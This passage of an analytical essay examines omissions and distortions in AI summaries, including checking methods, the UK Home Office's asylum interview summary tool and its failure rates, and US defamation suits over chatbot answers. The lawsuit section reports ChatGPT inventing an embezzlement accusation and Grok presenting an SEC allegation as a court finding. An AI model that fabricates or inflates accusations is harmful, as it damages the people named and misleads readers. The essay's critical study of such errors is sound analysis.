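The test may be circular, because the researchers built it by listing facts from transcripts and then found that listing facts from transcripts was the way to pass it. They also designed the pipeline, and their employer sells such tools. However, a simpler fact-listing method with different prompts did about as well on the paired test. A physician on the team also reviewed ten notes where the pipeline and the best ordinary judge disagreed, without knowing which verdict came from which, and agreed with the pipeline every time. Still, no clinician from outside the team has confirmed that a good note must contain the deleted facts. Until one does, the study shows that listing facts helps a judge find transcript facts missing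 from a note, but not necessarily that it helps find bad notes.

### Deciding which facts are critical

The pipeline's rule depends entirely on the word "critical", and models don't naturally agree about what it covers. When two frontier models graded the importance of the same 171 details, they gave the same grade 66% of the time. That sounds tolerable, but two graders who both call most things critical will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by measuring how far agreement exceeds the level expected by chance, up to a maximum of 1:

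kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

The models' kappa was 0.177, which implies that chance alone would have produced about 59% agreement. The models also disagreed in a consistent direction. Of the 52 details that one model graded as merely supporting, the other graded 37 as critical.

Fox and colleagues then wrote a rubric with four steps:

1. If the next clinician might do something different because of the error, it is critical.
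2. If the error removes a safety net or creates a hidden risk, it is also critical.
3. If it materially weakens the note as a record, it is supporting.
4. Otherwise it is peripheral.

A grader who can't decide chooses the lower grade. Under these rules, a missing drug allergy is critical, while the fact that a patient lives alone is usually supporting. The first step is roughly a materiality test applied to doctors instead of investors.

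With the rubric, kappa rose to 0.662. The rubric may not account for all of the increase, because the second test used a different pair of models and 683 items. On a harder comparison closer to the original one, kappa with the rubric was 0.50 to 0.56, still a large improvement.

Agreement doesn't make the grades correct, though. The rubric raised the share of details that one model called critical from 51% to 64%. More reassuringly, an independent clinician who applied the rubric to 12 findings from the census matched the existing grade on nine and differed by one step on three. The pipeline's own grades did less well. The team's physician reviewed ten facts that had triggered its alarm and at first called only one critical, then accepted six after a second look with more context. All ten were clinically important to some degree, but a stricter definition of "critical" would have produced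 a different detection rate.

### A guarantee made in advance

All of these methods check finished summaries for omissions. *Document Summarization with Conformal Importance Guarantees* (Kuwahara, Lin and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to limit omissions beforehand with conformal prediction, a statistical technique that uses past cases to set a threshold with a known failure rate.

Their method doesn't write new sentences. A model scores every sentence in the source document for importance, and the summary consists of the sentences at or above a threshold. Let *B* be the share of the important sentences that the summary keeps:

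*B* = important sentences kept ÷ all important sentences

The user chooses a target share β and a permitted failure rate α. The method then guarantees that

P(*B* ≥ β) ≥ 1 − α

With β = 1 and α = 0.1, at least 90% of summaries will contain every important sentence.

The threshold comes from a calibration set of documents in which someone has already marked the important sentences. Suppose there are 99 of them, and the user wants every important sentence kept with a 10% failure rate:

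1. For each document, find the important sentence with the lowest score. That score is the highest threshold that would still keep everything important in that document.
2. Rank the 99 scores from highest to lowest.
3. Use the 90th, which is the tenth from the bottom, as the threshold for new documents.

A new document also has a lowest important score. If the document resembles the other 99, that score is equally likely to land in any of the 100 positions in the combined ranking. The summary omits something important only if the score falls below the threshold, which happens in the bottom ten positions, so the chance of failure is 10 in 100. In general, the threshold is the score in position ⌊α(*n* + 1)⌋ from the bottom, where *n* is the number of calibration documents and the brackets mean rounding down.

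Bad scores from the model make the summaries longer but not less safe. If the model gives a vital sentence a low score in many documents, the threshold drops, so the summaries include more sentences.

Kuwahara and colleagues tested the method on earnings calls, customer-service chats, news, scientific papers and conversations between doctors and patients, using 100 calibration documents for each. On earnings calls, the success rate averaged over 400 random splits stayed close to the theoretical limits. For comparison, they simply prompted GPT-4o mini to summarise the calls while keeping a stated share of the important information. The target was success on 80% of summaries, but the model achieved only 55–70%. GPT-4o mini is old, and a current model would probably do better, but prompting alone still wouldn't give users a failure rate they could rely on.

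The drawback is that the summaries are long. On the earnings calls, the best scoring model could remove only 37% of the sentences while keeping at least 80% of the important ones in 80% of documents, even though only about a tenth of the sentences were important. Keeping 63% of a call hardly summarizes it, especially compared with the bullet points in Lee and colleagues' study of investment decisions.

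A second model can rewrite the selected sentences more concisely. In the tests, this kept more of the important content than asking for a summary directly, at about the same length. But the guarantee covers only the selection, so the rewriting can still lose facts.

Copying whole sentences prevents some half-truths. The invented filing reports the 12% growth and the one-time settlement in the same sentence, so this method could never produce summary C. It could still leave out the second sentence, about the customer, and it could also leave out the settlement if that were in a separate sentence.

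### What the guarantee depends on

"Important" in the formula means whatever the person who marked the calibration documents thought was important. As Kuwahara and colleagues point out, a doctor and a hospital administrator might mark different sentences in the same record, and each would get a different threshold. In some of the tests, software marked the sentences. GPT-4o mini marked 81% of the sentences in the medical conversations as important, which left little to remove. Even when the mathematical guarantee holds, a summary based on labels like these could omit what a particular reader needs.

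The new documents must also resemble the calibration set. A threshold set on the filings of large manufacturers may be unreliable for those of a small drug company whose survival depends on one trial. Even when the documents match, the 10% failure rate is an average, so the failures could all fall on the unusual filings, where an omission is likely to matter most.

Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, adapted the idea to AI summaries written in new words. Their system highlights source sentences that seem both important and missing from the summary, without changing the summary itself. It is meant to miss no more than 15% of the true omissions on average, and it missed between 2.0% and 10.4% across five kinds of medical text.

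This method highlights less text than highlighting everything important, because it can skip what the summary already covers. But on the longest hospital records it still highlighted about 236 of 359 sentences, or two-thirds of the record, which saves a doctor little reading.

The system looks more useful on shorter texts. In 75 reviews by three clinicians, those working without the highlights found 50.4% of the omissions. With the highlights, 79.0% of the omissions were either highlighted or found by the clinician, and the reviews took no longer. Much of that gain came from the highlights themselves, since the share that clinicians marked rose only to 60.3%, an increase that could be due to chance. The study didn't have clinicians grade the corrected summaries, so it can't show that patients would have ended up with better records.

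The labels are a weak point here too. Bedi and colleagues set their thresholds using GPT-5's judgments of which omissions were real. Two clinicians later labelled 15 of the consultations independently. Judged against one clinician's labels, the system left 6.7% of the omissions unhighlighted, which is within the 15% limit, but judged against the other's it left 21.0%.

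## The UK Home Office's summaries of asylum interviews

The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, relies on caseworkers to catch mistakes in its AI summaries of asylum interviews, much as clinicians are supposed to catch mistakes in AI notes before signing them. A caseworker, the civil servant who decides the claim, has to judge whether the applicant would face persecution at home. If a summary omits an arrest and the caseworker doesn't notice, the Home Office could send someone back into danger.

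### Where the summary enters the decision

Asylum applicants describe what they fled in an interview, and the transcript can run to 50 pages or more. The Asylum Case Summarisation tool condenses that transcript into a short text for the caseworker. According to the Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025), the tool is meant to reduce caseworkers' mental load and help them get to know a case faster or refresh their memory of it. A companion tool searches and summarises official information about applicants' home countries.

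The Home Office doesn't name the model in its published documents. Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, based on a six-month investigation by the British digital rights organisation, identifies it as GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Current models would probably make fewer errors, and the Home Office may soon have to switch to one. OpenAI told WIRED that it will retire GPT-4 in January, according to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026). If that includes the version this tool uses, the Home Office will need to measure the tool's error rates again.

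Two eight-week pilots ran in 2024, from May to June and from September to October. According to Open Rights Group's *Legal Opinion on the use of AI tools in the asylum process* (2026), the Home Office intended the tool to go live in January 2026. Alex Norris, the minister for border security and asylum until July, told Parliament in a written answer that it became operational on 27 April (Norris, *Asylum*, 2026). In another answer, given on the same day as the first, he described the tool as "not yet fully operational". Both statements could be true if some caseworkers received the tool before others, but Open Rights Group complains that the public record on these tools is full of such inconsistencies.

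### What the pilots measured

In the first pilot, 60 caseworkers had the tool and 15 worked without it. In the second, the groups were 45 and 15. The two pilots recorded 334 cases with the tool and 95 without. Caseworkers with the tool reviewed transcripts 23 minutes (32%) faster on average, which implies an average of about 49 minutes, down from 72.

The evaluation has several weaknesses and lists most of them. The Home Office chose two decision-making units based on availability rather than how typical they were. Caseworkers reported their own times. The evaluation doesn't mention random assignment, so the groups may have differed in experience or case difficulty.

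The survey figures are less reliable than they look because few people responded. Critics and ministers both cite the 23% of users who were not fully confident in the summaries, but that is six of the 26 people who answered the survey after the first pilot. The other percentages work out to 20 people who said the summary helped them understand a case quickly, 17 who would have kept using the tool, and only 11 who thought it gave the right amount of information. The second pilot's survey drew six replies, which the evaluators left out.

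A more important limit is that the pilots tested the tool with its worst summaries removed. Technical specialists read every summary before it reached caseworkers and removed the 9% they judged to be inaccurate or missing information. Caseworkers handled those cases in the usual way.

Nobody has described a similar filter since the rollout. An MP asked what the Home Office was doing to keep inaccurate or incomplete summaries from reaching caseworkers. Norris listed three measures, none of which would stop a bad summary before a caseworker read it: caseworkers must read all the evidence, quality checks cover interviews and decisions, and the department was setting up evaluation and feedback arrangements.

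The pilots' most reassuring result was obtained with the bad summaries filtered out. Home Office reviewers examined a sample of decisions, upheld a similar proportion in both groups, and blamed none of the faulty decisions on the tool. But the evaluation doesn't give the sample size. Even if the reviewers had examined all 429 decisions and upheld 90% in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would be about seven percentage points either way, so they could easily have missed a real fall from 90% to 85%.

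According to the evaluation's list of key findings, the tools "did not appear to impact" decision quality "during piloting", but according to its conclusion, "The tool did not impact on decision quality". The conclusion presents a pilot result as a general fact about the tool, as AI summaries of medical papers often do with trial results. The evaluators did recommend fixing the tool's limitations before a full rollout, monitoring it continuously in the early stages and evaluating it again on a larger scale.

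### Which failure rate is right?

After the rollout, Home Office specialists checked 203 summaries. *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026) reports, from freedom of information releases, that 139 passed and 45 failed, which leaves 19 in neither group.

The second stage of the process may partly explain the missing 19. Any summary that fails, or that a reviewer flags, goes to a second review. The specialists reviewed 56 summaries a second time, 11 more than had failed, so at least 11 must have been flagged without failing. If a flag is a third result alongside pass and fail, it accounts for 11 of the 19 and leaves eight unexplained. If reviewers can also flag a summary they have passed, the 11 may be unrelated to the 19.

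In the second review, 30 of the 56 summaries failed. Illingworth writes that these 30 "failed again", but up to 11 of them may have been flagged summaries that hadn't failed the first time.

The counts produce four different rates:

| What the rate describes | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Failed first review, out of all checked | 45 ÷ 203 | 22% |
| Failed first review, out of those with a pass or fail | 45 ÷ 184 | 24% |
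| Failed second review, out of all checked | 30 ÷ 203 | 15% |
| Failed second review, out of those sent to it | 30 ÷ 56 | 54% |

The 54% doesn't show how reliable the tool is overall, because the 56 summaries had already looked doubtful. For the first review, 203 is the safer denominator, which gives a failure rate of at least 22%, or 32% if all 19 unexplained summaries were failures. The 15% is the better figure if the second review overrules the first, which seems likely, though the Home Office hasn't made this clear.

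Open Rights Group uses 203 summaries as the denominator for both stages. According to the Electronic Immigration Network's report *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools*, the group acknowledges that the procedure for failing a summary is unclear, but calls both 22% and 15% "significantly higher" than the pilot's 9%. That description is fair for the 22% figure. If the specialists chose the 203 summaries at random, the 95% confidence interval around 22% runs from about 16% to 28%. The interval around 15% runs from about 10% to 20%, so its lower end is only just above the pilot's rate, which also has a margin of error. If the specialists picked summaries that they already suspected, neither rate would apply to the rest.

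Open Rights Group also states that specialists checked just 0.3% of the summaries generated between April and July. This estimate assumes about 70,000 cases, based on an average of 17,515 a month for four months, but the Home Office hasn't disclosed how many of those cases had a summary. The tool went live only at the end of April, and using three months of cases would raise the share only slightly, to about 0.4%.

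Checking such a small share of summaries is a serious problem for catching errors, because on either estimate more than 99% reach caseworkers without a specialist having read them. It isn't a problem for measuring the error rate, since precision depends mainly on how many summaries the specialists check. Open Rights Group goes too far in its finding that there is "no quality assurance" for the tool's summaries, because the error rates it reports come from these checks.

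### Omissions are scored but can't fail a summary

The specialists use a marking form with five criteria. The Home Office explained in September that a summary fails if they consider it "not useful as a case-orientation aid" or give it 2 or below for consistency, meaning its factual agreement with the interview. They also score relevance, meaning whether the summary includes the most important facts, but a summary can get the lowest possible relevance score and still pass.

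The Home Office enforces consistency, which roughly means that the source must support every claim in a summary. It records relevance, which roughly means that a summary must include key information, but does not enforce it. By contrast, a European company that left its main risk out of a prospectus summary would be breaking the law.

A summary could still fail because of an omission if a specialist decided that, without the missing fact, it no longer helped orient a caseworker. But a summary can orient a caseworker and still leave out the most important fact. Suppose a man says in his interview that police detained him twice for attending protests and burned him with cigarettes the second time. The summary "He fears the police because he attended protests" could pass despite omitting the torture, because it agrees with the transcript and tells a caseworker what kind of claim this is.

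Half-truths could get through as well. Suppose the man also says he went back to his home town last year, for one night and in hiding, to see his dying mother. The summary "He returned to his home town last year" would be true, but it would suggest he wasn't afraid to go.

The form also makes the rollout harder to compare with the pilot. The pilot's 9% included summaries with missing information, while the rollout's 22% includes such summaries only if the omissions made them inconsistent or useless for orientation. If a low relevance score could also fail a summary, the 22% would stay the same or rise. Some of the increase from the pilot could come from the new form, which also counts useless summaries, as the pilot's accuracy review may not have done.

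A reasonable argument for the current form depends entirely on caseworkers reading every transcript in full. If they do, they will come across the torture whether or not the summary mentions it, and the summary only has to point them in the right direction. An invented fact would be worse than an omission, because it could send them looking for something that isn't there.

### What 23 minutes imply about reading

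The government says caseworkers do read the underlying evidence. Norris told Parliament that they must read all evidence and case notes specific to the claimant before deciding, and that the tool can't be used to decide a claim. In October 2026 a Home Office spokesperson told WIRED that the tools "cannot be used in isolation". Regular quality checks cover whether the caseworker considered all the documents in the case.

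The 23 minutes that the tool saves would otherwise be spent reviewing the transcript. Illingworth argues that the tool saves this time only "to the extent that the summary replaces the record".

That is too strong, because a caseworker could save time without skipping anything. People read faster when they know what a document is about, and many caseworkers used the summary as a refresher, so it may have replaced a second reading rather than the first. The pilot also doesn't show that the summary is what the decision-maker "actually reads", as Illingworth describes it. But some of the saving probably comes from less careful reading. A 50-page transcript at 300 words a page has 15,000 words. Finishing it in 72 minutes requires reading 208 words a minute, and finishing it in 49 minutes requires 306, without counting the time spent on the summary. The average transcript may well be shorter,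 but 306 words a minute is fast for testimony in which a single date could decide the case.

Some caseworkers interviewed for the pilot said that the tool saved them very little time because the summary didn't show where in the transcript its information came from. Presumably they were trying to look things up. If so, the caseworkers who checked the summary most carefully saved the least time, and the average saving came mostly from the others. The designers left out the references deliberately, to keep the pilot version simple, and the evaluation suggests that they could revisit this decision. Johari (2026), writing on a refugee-law blog, objects that the tool reconstructs the applicant's account without indicating where it departs from the source.

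References would make false statements easier to find, but not omissions.

*AI in Asylum Decisions* (Alsherif and Deen, 2026), a briefing written partly by an Open Rights Group campaigner, points out that the Home Office doesn't require caseworkers to check the AI summary against the transcript. This doesn't contradict Norris, because a caseworker could read all 50 pages of the transcript, as required, and never notice that the summary had two events in the wrong order.

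The Home Office has set up an inbox for caseworkers to report bad summaries. It received seven reports in four months, while the specialists failed 45 of the 203 summaries they checked. Some caseworkers may have spotted errors and relied on the transcript instead, without reporting them. But these figures are not evidence that caseworkers provide a second check on the summaries.

Their working conditions make that harder too. EIN reports that the Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration, who monitors this part of the Home Office, found that managers focused on productivity, while training was compressed and quality assurance was limited. Between April 2024 and May 2025, 882 decision-makers left, an annual rate of 42.2%, typically after about 11 months in the job. New caseworkers with targets to meet have good reason to rely on summaries and little experience of judging when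 they shouldn't.

It isn't clear that the time saved has led to faster decisions. According to an Open Rights Group analysis reported by EIN, the average number of monthly initial decisions since April 2026 was about 42% lower than in the same period of 2025, and the average wait between interview and decision rose by 29%. These figures aren't enough to conclude that the tool failed, because many other things affect them. For example, WIRED reported that the number of people waiting for a first decision halved in the year to June, so caseworkers may have had fewer claims to decide.

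### Reading a false summary after the true account

Even if every caseworker reads the whole transcript, a false summary could affect the decision by changing what the caseworker remembers of the transcript.

Psychologists were studying this kind of error long before AI. In an experiment by Loftus and Palmer, people watched a video of a car accident and then estimated the cars' speed. Their estimates differed markedly depending on whether the question used a verb such as "hit" or "collided". *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (2024) describes this experiment and applies the idea to AI interviews with crime witnesses. In its illustration, a witness sees a knife, an AI system asks about a gun that was never there, and the witness later remembers a gun.

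An experiment with pictures is closer to the caseworker's situation. In *Synthetic Human Memories* (2024), 200 Americans looked at 24 images for two minutes and then played Pac-Man for two more. They then saw images labelled "AI-enhanced image", some of which contained subtle changes that nobody pointed out, and answered 24 questions about the originals. Some participants formed false memories from the altered images and videos.

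Caseworkers who use the summary as a refresher go through the same sequence. They read the transcript, do something else, read the AI summary and then have to recall what the applicant said. If the summary mentions one arrest where the transcript has two, a caseworker who read the transcript on Monday and the summary on Thursday may remember only one.

But the people in these experiments had to rely on their memory of a video or a flashed image, while a caseworker can reopen the transcript and search it. This should help only if something prompts the caseworker to look, and a false memory doesn't feel like missing information. Because the transcript and the summary are both text, a caseworker might also find it harder to remember which of the two a detail came from than someone who had watched a film and then read about it, though these experiments didn't test that.

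The order of reading also matters. A caseworker who reads the summary first has no memory of the transcript for it to distort, but the summary may shape what they look for. They might skim the pages about a second arrest, for example, because they think they already know the story. Reading the transcript last at least leaves the applicant's own words freshest in the caseworker's mind.

When asked about this kind of influence in the pilot's interviews, no caseworker felt that the summary had influenced their decisions. This is weak evidence, because people can't easily report that their memory has changed. The evaluation also states that the summary could not influence decisions because it doesn't replace any stage of the process. But a text can influence a decision without replacing a stage, and Norris told Parliament that AI would give caseworkers information that "further informs outcomes".

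The Home Office could measure the effect quite cheaply by planting one error or omission in each summary of a set of closed cases, giving caseworkers both the summary and the transcript, and counting how often the mistake appears in the written decision. Caseworkers might do better than the physicians who caught at most a third of the errors planted in AI-drafted messages to patients, since caseworkers have more time and a duty to read the source. Requiring every fact in a decision to cite a page of the transcript would also make them return to the applicant's words, although, like references in the summary, it wouldn't reveal a fact that both the summary and the decision had left out.

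### The applicant as a checker

Applicants could spot an important omission without searching the transcript, because they know what happened to them. They can already correct the record of their interview, but they can't correct the summary because the Home Office doesn't show it to them. Anna Turley, who succeeded Norris as minister, wrote in August that asylum seekers "are not specifically told AI has been used" in considering their claim. According to an earlier answer, in Parallel Parliament's *Asylum*, the department doesn't release details of its processes or tools to claimants, and adding AI hasn't changed this.

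Three barristers, Robin Allen, Dee Masters and Joshua Jackson, concluded in March 2026 that this use of AI is likely to be unlawful. According to EIN's *Legal opinion argues Home Office's use of AI in determining asylum claims*, they argue that fairness gives applicants a right to know that AI is being used and how, and to see the summary. They warn that a caseworker who relies on a faulty summary could overlook relevant evidence or base a decision on a "material error of fact", and that either could open the decision to challenge. They also point out that data protection law requires personal data to be accurate. Open Rights Group, which wants the Home Office to suspend the tool, commissioned the opinion. No court has ruled on its arguments.

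The barristers' argument about fairness is strongest where the caseworker relies on the summary. If caseworkers base every decision on the transcript, as the government maintains, an applicant who has corrected the transcript has already had a say in the evidence used to decide the claim. The government could also object that showing applicants the summary as well would take time, require interpreters and start arguments over wording.

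Those costs seem small compared with the benefit. The summary is short, most applicants have already gone through a much longer interview, and correcting a mistake before the decision is likely to be cheaper than an appeal after it. The Home Office could try it with a few hundred applicants and count how many point out a serious error or omission that its specialists missed.

Outsiders can currently check very little. The tool is not on the government's public register of algorithms, although the courts service and the prosecution service have registered their own summarising tools. The Home Office has refused to publish the prompt. In *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (2026), the information regulator (ICO) upheld the department's refusal to release further material about how it evaluated the pilots, on the grounds that the material concerned government policymaking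 and some of it had been provided in confidence. The regulator is now investigating the department's separate refusal to tell Open Rights Group how staff use the tools and what training they received.

The borders inspector may look into the tools next year. Bot Mutiny reports that the inspectorate has asked Open Rights Group for more information but won't confirm what it will inspect until it publishes its annual plan. The inspectorate has already found the "effectiveness and reliability" of one of the tools to be "varied". An inspector with access to the files could quickly find out what happened to the 19 summaries, and could compare a sample of decisions with both the summary and the transcript to see which one the caseworker had followed.

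## Lawsuits over AI summaries of court and regulatory records

A person whom a public chatbot misdescribes can find out and sue for defamation, unlike asylum applicants, who never see what the Home Office's tool writes about them. In the United States, the plaintiff generally has to prove that the defendant was at fault in publishing a false and damaging statement of fact about them to someone else. Some of these lawsuits are about AI summaries of court or regulatory records, so judges are starting to decide how faithful such summaries have to be.

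### The complaint ChatGPT couldn't open

In May 2023 Frederick Riehl, a journalist for the website AmmoLand.com, was researching a lawsuit that the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, had brought against Washington state's attorney general. He pasted parts of the complaint, the document setting out the foundation's claims, into ChatGPT and received an accurate summary, according to *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C*, the law firm Loeb & Loeb's account of the case that followed.

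Riehl then gave ChatGPT a link to the same complaint. ChatGPT replied that it had no internet connection and couldn't read the document. After Riehl kept trying, it produced a summary in which Mark Walters was the foundation's treasurer and the lawsuit accused him of embezzlement. Walters is a radio host who had nothing to do with the lawsuit, and nobody had accused him of embezzlement. Riehl worked out within about 90 minutes that the accusation was false.

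Walters sued OpenAI for defamation. On 19 May 2025, Judge Tracie Cason of a Georgia trial court granted OpenAI summary judgment on three independent grounds, ending the case without a trial. *Defamation in the AI Age* (Lambert, 2025) calls the ruling the first known US decision on defamation by AI with thorough reasoning.

The first was that ChatGPT's answer had no defamatory meaning, because a reasonable reader "in Riehl's position" would not have taken it as fact. ChatGPT had told him that it couldn't open the link and that its knowledge stopped before the lawsuit began. OpenAI's terms of use warned that answers could be inaccurate. Riehl also had the real complaint to check the answer against, and he knew from experience that ChatGPT could give what he called "flat-out fictional responses". Separately, Cason found that Riehl hadn't believed the accusation.

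The second ground was that Walters couldn't show fault. He had to show at least negligence, meaning that OpenAI took less care than a reasonable publisher would, but he offered no evidence of what a reasonable publisher would have done. OpenAI's expert testified that the company led the industry in reducing such errors, and Walters didn't rebut him. As a public figure, Walters also had to prove "actual malice", meaning that OpenAI knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was, and he couldn't.

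The third was that Walters couldn't recover damages. He admitted that the answer hadn't harmed him, and he couldn't get punitive damages, partly because he had never asked OpenAI for a retraction.

Walters had argued that merely releasing a chatbot known to invent things was negligent. Cason answered that this would make OpenAI liable for every error, however careful it had been. Her concern was reasonable, because a chatbot that gave a billion answers a day and defamed someone in only one of every ten million would still defame 100 people a day. A commentary from AEI, an American think tank, calls her reasoning sound policy because it rewards companies for warning users and reducing errors, and gives journalists a reason to check chatbots' answers.

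*ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, points out that OpenAI is big enough to define the industry's normal practice, so it will probably always meet a standard based on that practice, while smaller companies may not. The post also argues that Walters' case was too weak for other courts to learn much from it.

### What a disclaimer tells the reader

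Cason considered both the general warning in OpenAI's terms and ChatGPT's specific statement that it couldn't open the link. The specific statement was much more useful to Riehl because it showed that whatever came next was not a summary of the linked document. The general warning applied equally to the accurate summary of the pasted text and the invented summary, so it couldn't help him tell them apart.

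Courts should therefore give a general disclaimer much less weight. If "AI can make mistakes" were enough to stop a reasonable reader from believing an answer, no one could ever win this kind of case, as Eric Goldman's blog observes. Companies also sell these products as research assistants, which only makes sense if users believe most of what they read. (US securities law treats generic warnings with similar suspicion.)

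In two lawsuits against Google, readers had less reason than Riehl to doubt what they read. Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company, sued in March 2025 after Google's AI Overview described it as "currently facing a lawsuit from the Minnesota Attorney General" over deceptive sales practices. According to the complaint, there was no such lawsuit, and the sources Google cited didn't support the claim. The company alleges that customers cancelled contracts after seeing the claim, and it is seeking at least $110 million.

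A homeowner choosing an installer doesn't have a copy of the court file. The links may also make the answer look checked, though few people open them. The case could therefore be a better test of general disclaimers than Walters was. Quinn Emanuel's *Defamation in the AI Era*, a law firm's memorandum, reports that a federal court sent the case back to Minnesota's state courts in January 2026. No court seems to have ruled on the substance since.

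The other plaintiff is Robby Starbuck, an activist and filmmaker. He alleges that Google's chatbots accused him of rape, stalking and other crimes, and cited made-up sources. Google does not contend that the statements are true. Its lawyers relied heavily on Walters. The lawyer who argued Google's motion had also led OpenAI's defence in that case, according to Wilson Sonsini, which represented both companies.

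Google made the same argument in Delaware, saying that its warnings stopped any reasonable person from relying on the answers. In *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*, Judge Adams (2026) refused on 24 July to dismiss the case. Nobody yet knew what the warnings had said or who had seen them, Adams wrote, so the issue had to wait for evidence. Adams also noted that Delaware law doesn't require the recipient to have believed the statement. The finding that Riehl never believed the accusation was one of those that helped OpenAI, but a similar finding might not help Google.

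To show that the false statements had reached other people, Starbuck relied partly on an alleged answer from Google's AI that it had given them to 2,843,917 users. Google objected that Starbuck was asking the court to trust a system he accused of constantly lying about him. The objection seems fair, since a chatbot may have no access to such a count and could easily have made it up. But at this stage Delaware courts require only that a claim be possible, and Adams wouldn't rule out that the figure was right. Two people had also approached Starbuck about what they had read.

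This makes the ruling weak evidence of who will win. The Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?* (2026), a discussion with law professor Eugene Volokh, describes Delaware's pleading rules as unusually permissive. Google also accepted, for the purposes of its motion, that an AI answer can be defamatory, so Adams didn't have to decide that.

### How an allegation became a finding

AI systems allegedly made up the accusations against Walters, Wolf River and Starbuck. Sergii Grybniak's complaint instead alleges that AI answers drew on real records but changed their meaning, which is closer to the errors that careful summarisers make.

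Grybniak founded Opporty, an online marketplace for small businesses. In its *Complaint* (2020), the SEC alleged that he and the company had sold unregistered crypto tokens, raising about $600,000 from nearly 200 investors, and had misled buyers. For example, the SEC alleged that Opporty claimed to have more than 17 million businesses in its catalogue when it had bought a database that included government agencies. The SEC wrote that each defendant "has engaged in securities fraud".

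In September 2024 the court found that Grybniak and Opporty had sold the tokens without the required registration. It didn't decide whether they had committed fraud. It denied Grybniak's request for summary judgment on that question because the two sides disputed the facts behind every alleged misrepresentation. The parties settled before a trial could resolve those disputes.

Sergii Grybniak and Opporty International settled without admitting or denying the allegations, according to the SEC's public notice, *Sergii “Sergey” Grybniak and Opporty International, Inc* (2025). Grybniak had to pay a $100,000 penalty. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of New York (2025), in its final judgment, also barred him from taking part in securities offerings for three years and ordered both defendants not to break the registration rules or two parts of Section 17(a), an anti-fraud law.

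Grybniak has since sued Google and X over their AI systems' accounts of this history. *Two New Large Libel Models Lawsuits*, on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, quotes the disputed answers. The first quotation is apparently from Google's AI, and the second is from Grok, the chatbot on X.

| Source | Selling without registration | Fraud |
|---|---|---|
| SEC complaint, 2020 | Alleged | Alleged |
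| Court ruling, September 2024 | Found | Not decided, because the facts were in dispute |
| Final judgment, February 2025 | Order not to do it again | Order not to break two anti-fraud provisions, with no admission |
| Google's AI, as quoted in the suit | Not in the quoted words | "legally held responsible for making material misrepresentations" |
| Grok, as quoted in the suit | Not in the quoted words | "committed securities fraud", according to the SEC and "a federal court ruling" |

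As The Volokh Conspiracy notes, Grok's answer seems true of the SEC but false of the court. "According to the SEC, he committed securities fraud" would have been an accurate summary. Adding "and a federal court ruling" presents one side's accusation as a neutral judge's conclusion. Anyone deciding whether to invest with Grybniak would presumably treat an accusation and a ruling very differently.

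Google's wording is easier to defend because a court did impose a penalty on Grybniak and order him not to make material misrepresentations, which a casual reader might well call being "held responsible". But the order isn't a finding that he had made any. The two provisions in the judgment also don't require intent to deceive, as the Supreme Court held in Aaron v. SEC (1980). The SEC had alleged violations that do require intent or recklessness, but the judgment's orders don't include them.

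The records make this mistake easy. The SEC's headline refers to a final judgment for an "Unregistered and Misleading ICO" (an initial coin offering, or sale of new tokens), although no court had found the offering misleading. One provision of the judgment bans conduct that would operate as "a fraud or deceit". The judgment also contains the words "the allegations in the complaint are true and admitted by Defendants", but they apply only to whether Grybniak could escape the debt through bankruptcy. A model that copied the court's words exactly but omitted that limit would report a full confession.

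A claim check could also miss the error if the software that splits a summary into claims drops "according to" and keeps only "Grybniak committed securities fraud". The AI judge can then find that assertion in the SEC's complaint and mark it as supported. For legal documents, each claim has to include who said it and whether they were alleging, finding or agreeing to it.

Neither lawsuit appears to have produced a ruling by early December 2026.

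### The fair report privilege

Defamation law had its own test for summaries of official records long before AI. The test exists because a person who repeats a false accusation is normally as liable as the person who first made it. Without an exception for these summaries, a newspaper that accurately reported a lawsuit would have to pay damages if the plaintiff's claims turned out to be lies, and few newspapers would cover the courts.

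The exception is the fair report privilege. Section 74 of New York's Civil Rights Law bars civil actions over "a fair and true report" of a judicial or other official proceeding. It could apply to Grybniak because he lived in Brooklyn when the SEC sued him. "True" here means true to the proceeding, so a report can be privileged even if the accusation it describes is false. This is the source-only test of faithfulness. Section 74 does not protect any libel that the publisher adds to the report.

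The leading case, Holy Spirit Association v. New York Times (1979), concerned articles about intelligence reports that a congressional subcommittee had released. New York's highest court held that a news report only has to be "substantially accurate". Judges should not examine its language "with a lexicographer's precision", because journalists have to condense events and meet deadlines.

Courts usually ask whether a report gets the gist right. In Masson v. New Yorker Magazine (1991), the US Supreme Court asked whether a statement would affect the reader's mind differently than the truth would have. That case was about altered quotations, but the Second Circuit applied the same idea to Section 74 in Karedes v. Ackerley Group (2005). This test is close to the same-decision standard, except that the judge imagines the reader's reaction instead of measuring it.

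A sentence can pass a gist test and still fail a strict claim check. Quinn Emanuel's memorandum says of the lawsuit in ChatGPT's answer to Riehl, "The lawsuit did not exist." This is literally false, because the foundation had sued the attorney general, but the gist is right, because no lawsuit accused Walters of embezzlement. A strict AI judge would have good reason to fail the sentence, but I expect it would not give any reader a worse opinion of anyone.

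The Supreme Court has already ruled on a summary that omitted the word "alleged". In Time, Inc. v. Pape (1971), *Time* magazine had reported on a government commission's account of a police raid in Chicago. The commission was repeating allegations from a lawsuit, but *Time* presented them as the commission's findings. The Court ruled for the magazine, holding that because the commission's report "bristled with ambiguities", misreading it was not actual malice. But the Court warned that its decision did not make "alleged" a superfluous word.

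Google and X could make a similar argument about the SEC's headline and the language of the judgment. They could also argue that the gist was accurate. The regulator had accused Grybniak of fraud, a court had ruled that he sold securities illegally, and he had paid $100,000, so a reader who knew all this might not think much better of him than one who read Grok's answer. But Grok's answer still seems unlikely to count as accurate in gist, because the fraud accusation had been left unresolved and the false part of the answer made it sound proven.

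### Whether the privilege suits AI summaries

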